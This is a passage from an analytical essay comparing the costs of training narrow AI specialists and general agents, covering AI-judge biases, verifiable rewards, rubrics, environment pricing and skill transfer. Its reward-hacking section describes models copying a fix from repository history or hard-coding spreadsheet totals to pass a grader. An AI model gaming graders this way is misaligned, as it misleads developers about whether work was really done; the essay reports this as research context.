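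Feedback for ten thousand tasks would then cost about $600 million, whether or not the tasks needed expert knowledge. AI feedback saves 29% on an easy task and 95% on an expert one. It would also be faster, taking hours to days for about 11,000 pairs by Sarr's estimate, whereas Skywork's annotators would have needed roughly a month. A developer could afford to collect new labels whenever the agent changed, which would make reward overoptimisation easier to control.

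The saving on contracts depends on whether the AI judge can replace a lawyer. The experiments so far have covered summaries and everyday conversation, which most readers can assess.

### Errors that training can exploit

A judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels, but a consistent preference for the wrong thing does not. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured such preferences in five models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared pairs of equally good answers, so any consistent preference was a bias. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with a given feature, minus the share in which it chose the other answer.

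The largest bias was towards formatting such as headings and bullet points. On answers with the same content, the bias score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. The formatting might have made the answers easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

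Three judges favoured answers padded to nearly three times the length, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The order of the answers hardly mattered, with scores of at most 0.04. This looks like progress since 2023, when Lee's smallest judge chose the same position 56% of the time after the researchers swapped the answers. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, found that order still affected many of them and length affected them more.

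Soumik is an independent researcher who tested each bias on a small set of artificial examples, and newer models may behave differently. But the formatting bias appeared in models from three companies. A refund agent trained on labels from a judge with this bias could learn to send bereaved customers a bulleted list. This would raise its score, and nothing in the training loop would reveal the problem.

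Something similar happened in the first experiment with AI feedback. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful requests. They reduced the problem by rewriting the principles and using many of them. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it gave its choice a probability close to 100%, so they also capped the probabilities used as labels at 60%.

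Human labels don't prevent this kind of exploitation. In Lee's experiment, systems trained on human labels and systems trained on AI labels both learned to end summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward models favoured them. The researchers deleted these before showing the summaries to people.

An answer's style can mislead a grader into preferring it even when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues at Skywork reported results on a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers and varies their style. One of the company's earlier reward models, with 27 billion parameters, picked the correct answer 71.9% of the time when the styles matched, but only 42.1% of the time, which is worse than chance, when the incorrect answer had the more attractive style. Their best new 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% and 93.5% respectively, so better training data can remove much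 of this weakness.

A developer can also improve the judge. Soumik had judges score replies on several criteria, reason step by step and compare each pair in both orders. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human choices by 7.5 percentage points to 71.0%, at about $0.001 a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.5 points and reached 69.5%, at about 15 times the price. The refund developer could also strip out formatting before passing the replies to the judge. But these fixes only address known biases, and each new task may have its own.

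Model judges also tend to favour their own outputs, as *MM-JudgeBias* found. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a "reported or expected" preference of 10% to 25% for outputs from the judge's own model family, but did not measure it. This bias could distort a comparison between a specialist and a general agent if the judge were the same general model or a closely related one.

### Judging expert work

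Results from 2025 do not support Sarr's claim that a capable model judge gives consistent, expert-level evaluations in every field with the same amount of computation. Liu and colleagues reported scores on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively better, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 59.8% overall and 50.6% on questions of knowledge. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 86.2% overall and 100% on code, but only 67.5% on knowledge.

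Models have improved since then, so today's best judges would probably score higher. The pattern still suggests that developers shouldn't assume a judge that evaluates code well will be equally good with contracts. A judge can work through code step by step, but if it has never learned a rule of contract law, it can't work the rule out by thinking longer.

JudgeBench does not measure agreement with lawyers or doctors either. Two drafts of a contract can both be legally correct yet differ in how much risk they leave with the client. Lee and colleagues recommended treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, though they had not tested AI feedback in any of these fields.

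A developer can check an AI judge on its own task fairly cheaply. If two lawyers each compare 400 pairs of drafts at $25 a comparison, the labels cost $20,000. An agreement rate of around 75% between the AI judge and a lawyer would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The lawyers' agreement with each other gives a standard for comparison. If they agree on 80% of pairs and the AI judge matches each of them on 76%, it is probably usable, but if it matches them on only 60%, the developer needs more labels from lawyers. Checking a hundred expert tasks this way would cost $2 million.

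### Using people only where they help most

A developer could pay lawyers to label only the difficult pairs and have a model label the rest. If two lawyers judged a tenth of the contract pairs, the total for the task would be about $185,000 instead of $1.31 million.

It is hard to choose the right tenth of the pairs to send to people. The natural method, sending those on which the judge's votes are split, may miss many of its errors. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, on average about 92% of the votes on a conversation agreed with the majority, and fewer than 1% of pairs ended in a tie. Their other judge disagreed with people on about a quarter of helpfulness comparisons. If the first judge was wrong about as often, its votes mostly agreed on many of the pairs it got wrong.

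Liu and colleagues used human labels to find the weak points in Skywork's reward model. They tested the model on pairs that people had verified, then looked for unverified pairs similar to those it got wrong. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each mistake. For correct answers, they retrieved fewer pairs the more confident the model was, with four if it had given the right choice a 60% probability and one if it had given 90%. They repeated the process over eight rounds.

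A group of general models, rather than people, then labelled most of these difficult pairs. For each pair, the researchers put similar human-labelled examples into the models' instructions. In a test on the first round, ordinary model labelling raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human labelling raised it by 2.3. Model labelling with human-labelled examples scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary model labelling. This gain is much smaller than the one from human labelling, but the same examples can guide millions of labels. The final dataset had 26 million pairs, and people fully verified less than 2% of them.

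Different starting points explain much of the gap between the 0.1-point gain and the large gains that Banerjee's team got for a few hundred dollars. The team's models had little or no training for the task, whereas Skywork was trying to improve a reward model that was already good. Both results fit a pattern in which AI labels quickly and cheaply bring a system to a moderate level, after which carefully collected human labels help more.

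If so, it makes sense to start with AI labels and then pay people to label the cases where the system still fails. Banerjee's mixing experiment did not test this, because it combined all the data in a single training run without choosing which pairs people should label. Lee's team also saw no gain from combining both sets of labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, researchers proved this year that methods combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones can recover human preferences. These methods generally use the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. For contracts, the 400 pairs from the lawyers' check could also serve this purpose.

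### Dependence on general models

In all these experiments, the AI labels came from models with broad training. A refund judge has to understand a customer's complaint, interpret a written policy and notice whether a reply is rude, and a general model can already do all three. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. A narrow system trained this way gets its standard of good work from a general model.

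Specialists trained on AI feedback depend on a general model to judge their work, but the judge doesn't have to be autonomous. It answers one question at a time and doesn't need permission to send emails or issue refunds. A company could therefore use a general model as a judge while refusing to deploy general agents. But it could not present its specialists as a way to avoid building general models at all.

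Cheap labels reduce the cost disadvantage of a collection of narrow systems, but the developer of a general agent can buy the same labels at the same price. A shop may still have reasons to train a refund agent even if it already has a general model that can recognise a good refund reply. A smaller specialist may cost less to run, and judging a reply can be easier than writing one. Lee's team used their smallest model to label summaries for a system of the same size, and evaluators still preferred the trained system to its starting point 68% of the time.

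A small specialised judge might make narrow systems less dependent on large general models. Without special training, small judges are less accurate. Lee's smallest judge agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, against 78.0% for the largest. Training can make up for much of this difference. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from Liu and colleagues scored 75.2, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Their main 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.8, against 70.4 for GPT-4o. It also scored 76.6% on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, ahead of o3-mini, but was well behind o3-mini on code.

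The company ran these tests itself, and they cover many subjects, so they do not show how well a judge for refunds alone would perform. They do show that a developer can score attempts without consulting a large general model each time. But training the small judges still depended on general models. The judges started from the general base models Llama and Qwen, and strong general models supplied many of their training labels.

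The developer would also have to return to the general model for new labels as the refund agent changes. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having a general model score the attempts during training, without a reward model. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a system trained with a reward model that had learned from the same general model's labels. Going without the general model's help therefore lowers quality as well as costing money.

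Openly available models remove the dependence on a particular supplier. Banerjee's team used only models that anyone can download, partly so that no company could change the judge during the study. A developer could do the same and keep its judge for years, but someone would still have had to train that general model. To avoid depending on a general model at all, the developer would have to train the small judge on human labels alone, which for contract review would again cost $1.31 million.

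## Automatic graders and training environments

For some tasks, a program can score each attempt by checking the result, without a human or model judge. For a bug fix, the program runs the software's tests, and for a mathematics problem, it compares the answer with the known one. Researchers call such scores verifiable rewards. In the simplest case, a correct result scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

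An agent trained on these scores is not strictly a narrow reward-modelled system, because no model has learned to predict anyone's judgements. But a developer can restrict it to one task in the same way and sell it for the same work, so the cost of automatic grading also matters to the proposal.

### Why developers moved to automatic graders

Reward models trained on preference pairs need fresh labels as the agent changes. They also tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*. By contrast, a test for a software bug applies the same standard to every attempt, so the developer can train for much longer without buying new labels.

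OpenAI trained o1, which it released in 2024, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Other developers followed, and later extended the method to office work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of improvement came from training done after the base model was built. Companies that supply training data also moved toward reinforcement learning. A product head at Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

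### A coding task

Suppose the online shop's software used to wrongly reject returns made on the last day of the 30-day refund period. An engineer fixed the bug last year and added a test for that day. To make a training task from this, a developer restores the code to its state before the fix and puts it in a container, an isolated copy of the software with everything it needs to run. The developer then writes a prompt describing the fault and asking the model to repair it. The model reads the files, edits the code, runs it and stops when it has finished. The grader then runs the engineer's test, which failed before the model's edits, along with the older tests, which already passed. The attempt scores 1 only if every test passes.

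GRPO, a common training method, has the model try the same task many times and compares the attempts. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in a successful attempt more likely, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and the steps in a failed attempt less likely, because it scored 0.25 below. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, the scores don't differ, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

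Developers can produce such tasks in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection that began with 450,000 code changes from 30,000 public projects. Its makers kept changes that solved a well-described problem and came with tests. They had a language model write the installation instructions, then checked that at least one test failed before the change and that all the failing tests passed afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model.

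This works because programmers leave a public record of problems, solutions and tests. A clerk who decides a refund leaves at most a record of the problem and the solution, so someone still has to write the test.

### A spreadsheet task

For a spreadsheet task, the training environment is a working copy of a program like Excel. The model is prompted to turn a file of raw sales into a pivot table, a kind of summary table, that shows revenue by region. It opens the file, selects the data, inserts the table and chooses which column to add up. The grader compares the finished table with a reference solution.

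Suppose there are four regions. If the model adds up units sold instead of revenue, all four figures are wrong and the attempt scores 0. If it gets three regions right and leaves one out, the developer has to decide whether that scores 0 or 0.75. Partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from, but it also rewards a table that would mislead a manager. The developer also has to anticipate harmless differences. A correct table with the regions in another order should pass, but a grader that compares cell by cell would reject it.

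Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026. They report that a spreadsheet environment costs more to build than a container for one code repair but can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often contains a single task.

### Reward hacking

A model can score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In the refund repair, the container may still hold the project's later history, including the engineer's fix, which the model can copy. A model with internet access can also search for the solution. In the spreadsheet task, the model could type the four totals into ordinary cells. A grader that checks only the numbers would accept them, even though the table would not update with new sales.

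Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. One founder said that checking a grader takes "many many iterations". A loophole is usually easier to fix than a reward model's bias, because a programmer can delete the later history or add a check for a real pivot table. But a model that makes millions of attempts may find the loophole before the programmer does.

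Even a grader without loopholes measures only what its author thought to check. As one researcher told Barber and Denain, many programs can pass the same tests, and some are better designed than others.

### Rubrics for work without exact answers

Much professional work has no single correct result, so developers use rubrics, lists of criteria that a model judge checks for each output. Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at Scale AI, turned the criteria into a score with this formula:

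r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each c is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if not, and each w is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, the score is an ordinary verifiable reward. With several criteria that need interpretation, the score depends on a model's judgement, as it does with AI feedback. A developer can also combine the two, for example by having a program check the refund amount and a model judge the explanation.

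One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood during the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the problem too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending about 150 units) weighted 1.0 each, three important ones weighted 0.7 each, an optional one weighted 0.3, and one about avoiding a common mistake weighted 0.9. The seven weights add up to 5.3.

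An answer that recommends all 780 units, about five times the recommended dose, could still earn 1.7 of the 5.3 points, a score of 0.32, for applying the formula and using the patient's data correctly. If the model's other attempts averaged less than 0.32, training would make the overdose more likely. Gunjal and colleagues found that adding up fixed points in this way was brittle. They got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

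They used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For medicine, they tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. It scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on the judge's scores without a rubric. On multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the medical gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This is much less of a concern for the multiple-choice result.

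A smaller experiment separated the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of good reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Training on a judge's plain marks scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it had a model-written rubric without a reference answer. When a model wrote the rubric from the reference answer, the score reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from doctors' own rubrics. They claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed marking against a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points.

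A model can therefore write the rubric, but it writes a better one when it has a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for every prompt, with criteria such as "response is concise", and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. A developer who reused one rubric for every medical question would probably get worse results too.

Rubrics reduce the need for a large judge. In tests with judges of several sizes, models trained with rubrics scored 25.0% to 27.9%, compared with 22.0% to 25.4% without them, and the gain was largest with the smallest judge. However, the strongest rubrics came from capable general models, so some of the dependence on such models shifts from grading answers to writing criteria.

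Later work has used rubrics alongside programmed checks. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues have subject experts help design rubrics for agents.

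### What tasks and environments cost

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. The environment is a separate expense. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of a website at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. The blogger andersonbcdefg claims in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that AI developers sometimes pay millions. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, published later in 2026, gives a similar figure.

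If the refund developer buys a copy of an order system for $20,000 and 200 tasks at $200 each, the total is $60,000, about the same as the earlier estimate for training with AI labels. With a $300,000 copy and 200 tasks at $2,000 each, the total is $700,000. At these prices, ten thousand narrow AI systems would cost between $600 million and $7 billion, which overlaps with the estimate of $850 million to $13.1 billion for human feedback. A shop that owns its order system could save money by setting up a test version instead of buying a copy.

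A program can score one more attempt for almost nothing, so the cost of automatic grading per attempt depends mainly on the price of the task and the number of attempts that share it. If the model tries a task 64 times in each of five training runs, a $200 task costs $0.63 per scored attempt and a $2,000 task costs $6.25. Skywork's human labels cost at most $0.70 a pair, though the comparison is rough because a pair of chat replies is much quicker to judge than a long piece of work. For contracts, one comparison by a lawyer costs $25, so even a $2,000 task would be cheaper per attempt if someone could write a reliable grader for it.

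Experts account for much of the price of a task. According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers build the environment while finance professionals, doctors or lawyers design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them. People still write most rubrics. ChinaTalk gives the example of hiring management consultants and designers to define a good presentation for a slide-making environment. These people now have to decide in advance what a good output is and how a model might fake one, instead of comparing thousands of outputs. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding such experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

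Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts produce at least one success about 73% of the time. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might discard the task and buy a harder one. Environments last longer, and Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-off purchases that developers reuse for later models. The need to replace tasks slightly favours narrow systems, because the developer of a refund agent can stop buying tasks when the agent is good enough, while the developer of a general agent keeps needing harder ones.

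### Computing costs and the case for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should spend a lot on each task because training on it is expensive. In August 2025, they projected that within a year an average attempt at a task would use 500,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would cost $2,400. A developer who chose a poor $100 task to save money would then waste far more on computing.

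Erdil and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, so they have an interest in persuading developers to pay more. Their $2,400 is also a projection, although Barber and Denain cite it as an estimate of what developers spend. They based it on the price customers paid to use xAI's Grok 4, because xAI could have sold the same computing to customers. If the computing cost xAI a third of that price to provide and had no other buyer, the figure would fall to $800.

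Attempts by a small specialist would cost much less. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the average attempt at a problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, uses about 20,000 tokens. If a small model used that many at an assumed $1 per million, 64 attempts would cost $1.28, and five runs of 64 would cost $6.40. The refund developer would lose little by trying a cheap task and discarding it if it didn't help. The argument for expensive tasks therefore applies mainly to developers training large models on long jobs.

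Some tasks are expensive to grade even when the model is small. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 per experiment, grading 64 attempts would cost $32,000, so a developer needs simulations or far fewer attempts.

### Who buys the tasks

By September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to a news report that Barber and Denain cite. That amount is within the range estimated above for ten thousand narrow systems, so a large AI company could probably afford the tasks for that many, though smaller companies could not.

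More recent figures cover spending on training data in general, without separating out environments. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue puts total spending with outside suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and predicts more than $100 billion by 2030, assuming developers will need data as much as computing power. Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimates that customers were paying Mercor at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor, which built its business on supplying human experts, also bought the environment builder Deeptune in July.

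Most of this money comes from companies that train general models. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. They also say that OpenAI pools data from its separate projects to train later models. The same model learns many jobs from environments that each teach a particular one.

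A smaller market exists for specialists. Kourabi and Patel describe start-ups that train small models for businesses, often to do one job such as handling support tickets or extracting figures from company filings. These start-ups charge about a fifth of the price of OpenAI's equivalent service, but they often lose money. Part of Mercor's growth has reportedly come from businesses developing their own models. Its co-chief executive Brendan Foody said that "every job in the economy will need its own AI agents", according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Mercor would profit if he were right, and even then the agents for separate jobs could run on one general model.

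Developers of narrow systems could save money by waiting to buy training environments, but by then they would already be competing with general models. ChinaTalk reports that environments lose value as models improve, which gives sellers a reason to offer them to as many customers as possible. The refund developer might then buy a non-exclusive copy for a fraction of what the first customer paid. But the price falls largely because general models have already learned the skill that the environment teaches.

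## Sharing training costs across tasks

The cost estimates so far multiply the cost of one narrow system by the number of tasks, which ignores any training the tasks could share. Narrow systems can share a base model, and the developer of a general agent can share even more of the training by training one model on all the tasks together.

### Fixed costs

Suppose a developer wants systems for T tasks. It can train each one from scratch at a cost of F, or pay G for a base model and then a for each copy that it adapts to a task. The totals are:

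Separate systems: T × F

Shared base model: G + T × a

They are equal at

T = G / (F − a)

Sharing a base model is cheaper than training each system from scratch only if there are more tasks than this and adapting a copy costs less than training a new system.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, gave a hypothetical example in which automating any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion from scratch. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. The formula gives T = 999 / (1,000 − 1) = 1, so one task costs $1 trillion either way. Two tasks cost $2 trillion separately and $1.001 trillion with the shared model. A hundred cost $100 trillion separately and $1.099 trillion with the shared model.

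Barnett concluded that automation could spread quickly once the general model exists, because each further task costs a thousandth of what the first one did. He also concluded that a few companies would supply the base models, since few can afford G. He was criticizing Drexler's model of task-focused services, which Drexler proposed before developers routinely adapted large base models.

The result depends on how much of the training cost the tasks share, which is 99.9% with the numbers Barnett chose. If each system costs $100,000 to train from scratch or $60,000 to adapt from a base model that costs $1 billion, the developer needs 25,000 tasks to break even. But training a system from scratch for office work is very unlikely to be that cheap.

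A developer can also download an open base model and pay nothing towards G. Barnett's argument therefore doesn't count against specialists that share a base model. Choosing between them and a single general agent depends on what each costs to run, and on whether training for one task helps with the others.

### Running costs

A developer pays for training once, but computing power costs money every time the system does a job. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that serving more users spreads out the cost of training but not this recurring cost. A small specialized model needs less computation for each word than a large general one. Barnett expected specialized models to survive for this reason, at least for tasks such as translation that a small model can do acceptably. He thought a job like running a company might need so much general ability that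 shrinking the model would not be worthwhile.

If one use costs u_general with the general model and u_narrow with the specialist, the specialist repays its adaptation cost after this many uses:

N = a / (u_general − u_narrow)

If the specialist saves one cent per use, a $500,000 labelling contract of the size Lambert describes would take 50 million uses to recover. The $400 that Banerjee's team spent on a good set of AI labels would take 40,000 uses. Both figures leave out computing power and engineering. The earlier estimate of about $60,000 for a refund agent trained on AI labels includes them, and would take 6 million uses to recover.

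A saving of one cent per use is too high an estimate for short questions. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) priced answers to benchmark questions at May 2026 rates. On mathematics problems, the most accurate model cost about 0.14 cents a question and the cheapest about 0.006 cents. If each use saved the difference, recovering the $400 would take about 300,000 uses, and recovering the $500,000 would take about 370 million. The cheapest model got only 14.5% of the problems right, against 81.8% for the most accurate, so adaptation would first have to close a large gap.

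One cent is too low an estimate for longer jobs. Suppose a refund case involves reading 20,000 tokens of messages, orders and policy, and writing 1,000. At the prices in the same paper, GPT-4o would cost 6 cents and the small model Llama 3.1-8B about 0.2 cents. At a saving of about 5.8 cents per case, it would take 8.6 million cases to recover the $500,000 contract and about 6,900 to recover the $400.

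*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives a similar rule for a company choosing between a fine-tuned local model and a commercial one. Fine-tuning pays off when the labels cost no more in total than making the same decisions with the commercial model. For example, a thousand labels at $0.70 each cost $700, which is the price of about 91,000 commercial decisions at 0.77 cents each. This version of the rule assumes the local model costs nothing to run. The researchers add that a company may care more about whether its data can leave its premises, or about reaching accuracy that the commercial model can't.

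The cost per query of running a specialist depends on how heavily its computer is used. *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) compares owning hardware with paying for each query. For analysing images, owning becomes cheaper than GPT-4o at only 8 queries an hour, because GPT-4o costs 0.77 cents a query, but it takes 309 queries an hour to become cheaper than a hosted open model. For text, the thresholds are 617 queries an hour against GPT-4o mini and 2,684 against a hosted Llama 3.1-8B. A specialist with its own machine and a few dozen short text queries an hour would therefore cost more than paying for each query, even if its training had been free. Several specialists can share a machine, but someone has to manage the sharing.

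*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that, with heavy use, a small open model running on a $2,000 graphics card saves enough to cover the card's price within 0.4 to 3 months, depending on which commercial model it replaces. The small model performed about 12% worse than GPT-5, however, and adapting it to one task would cost extra.

The saving from using a specialist also shrinks over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as small models match older large ones and models reason in fewer words. Suppose a general agent costs 1.2 cents per use and a specialist costs 0.2 cents. If the general agent's cost falls smoothly by a factor of five each year and the specialist's stays the same, their costs are equal after about 13 months. To repay $500,000 in that time,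 the specialist would need about 125 million uses a year.

This is a harsh assumption, because better chips and software make specialists cheaper too. But to benefit from a better base model, the developer has to pay for the adaptation again. Epoch AI also warns that its trend may partly reflect benchmarks, because small models trained to copy larger ones do disproportionately well on them. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, though brittleness would matter less for a specialist that only handles refund requests.

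### A few large tasks and many small ones

Some tasks come up far more often than others. Suppose 10,000 tasks account for 10 billion uses in total. The most common task has about a billion uses, the second most common has half as many, the third has a third as many as the first, and so on down to about 100,000 for the least common. The number of tasks that justify a specialist depends heavily on the cost of building one, as the table shows for a saving of one cent per use.

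| Cost of one specialist | Uses needed | Tasks that repay it | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (human labels) | 50 million | 20 | 37% |
| $60,000 (AI labels, computing and staff) | 6 million | 170 | 58% |
| $400 (AI labels alone) | 40,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

At $60,000 each, specialists would do more than half of the work but cover fewer than 2% of the tasks. The other 9,830 tasks would need a general model or a person. If labels were the only cost, every task could have its own specialist, so the obstacle for rare tasks is mostly the cost of instructions, testing and staff time. A developer who automated those steps could build specialists for many more of the rarer tasks.

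The developer of a general agent still has to teach it the rare tasks. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that each skill requires example work and grading criteria from at least hundreds of human experts, and that developers can afford this because the model uses what it learns across billions of sessions. But counting tax-return sessions toward the cost of expert data on contracts is only an accounting choice unless training on contracts also makes the model better at tax returns.

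### Which skills carry over

If training on one task never carried over to others, a general agent would need as much feedback for each task as a specialist does. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* comes close to claiming that it never does, arguing that models do well on tasks they have trained on, tend to fail on novel ones and show no notable signs of generalisation. Experiments have found more transfer than that, but it is very uneven.

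Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a dataset called Guru of automatically checkable problems from six fields. They trained each copy of a base model on 3,000 examples from a single field and tested it on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved with training from other fields. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do improved substantially only with training on examples of the same kind. In mathematics and code, training from other fields raised scores much less on the harder tests than on the easier ones.

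In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 5,000 examples from each of four fields. This table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
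| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

In this experiment, training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but no amount of mathematics training would have replaced the logic examples. Both teams suspect that the base models had already seen plenty of mathematics in their broad training, so almost any further training brought out what they had learned, while the logic problems had to be learned from scratch. Neither team tested this directly, but if they are right, a company's internal procedures would probably be more like the logic problems, because few of them appear in public text.

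Mathematics does not always benefit easily from training on other fields. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also finds uneven transfer among four fields, but mathematics was the hardest to improve by training on the others, although training on it helped them most. Writing database queries was the most isolated skill. It is a plausible product for a narrow system, and it seems to need its own training whether the goal is a narrow system or a general agent.

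### Does mathematical training improve other work?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that did well on mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not carry over to other fields. The training method seemed to matter most, so they trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics in different ways.

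Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on mathematics from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its average also rose from 30.2% to 51.0% on four other reasoning tests, covering science, code, planning and medicine, and from 45.7% to 53.2% on tests of conversation, instruction following and similar skills. A copy trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions did nearly as well on mathematics, at 49.8%, but fell to 21.1% on the conversational tests.

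About two-thirds of the gain on other reasoning came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The imitating copy reached 68.6% on the same test, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The losses are harder to explain this way. A developer who adapts a general model by imitation on one subject may need to pay for more training to restore what the model forgot.

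In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the mathematics problems from Huan's experiment to train two base models, Qwen and Gemma, with reinforcement learning. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests outside it, their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help in every area. A developer therefore can't assume that transfer measured on one base model will hold for another.

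Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each strategy. For example, a model may be able to solve a problem either with a formula or by searching through every possibility. If formulas earn most of the rewards in training, the model uses them more often, including on new problems that resemble the training ones. This helps when a formula can solve the new problem and hurts when only a search would work. In a sample of 240 questions, Qwen's average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question, so training did more than increase the use of the most common approach.

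### Losses between agent tasks

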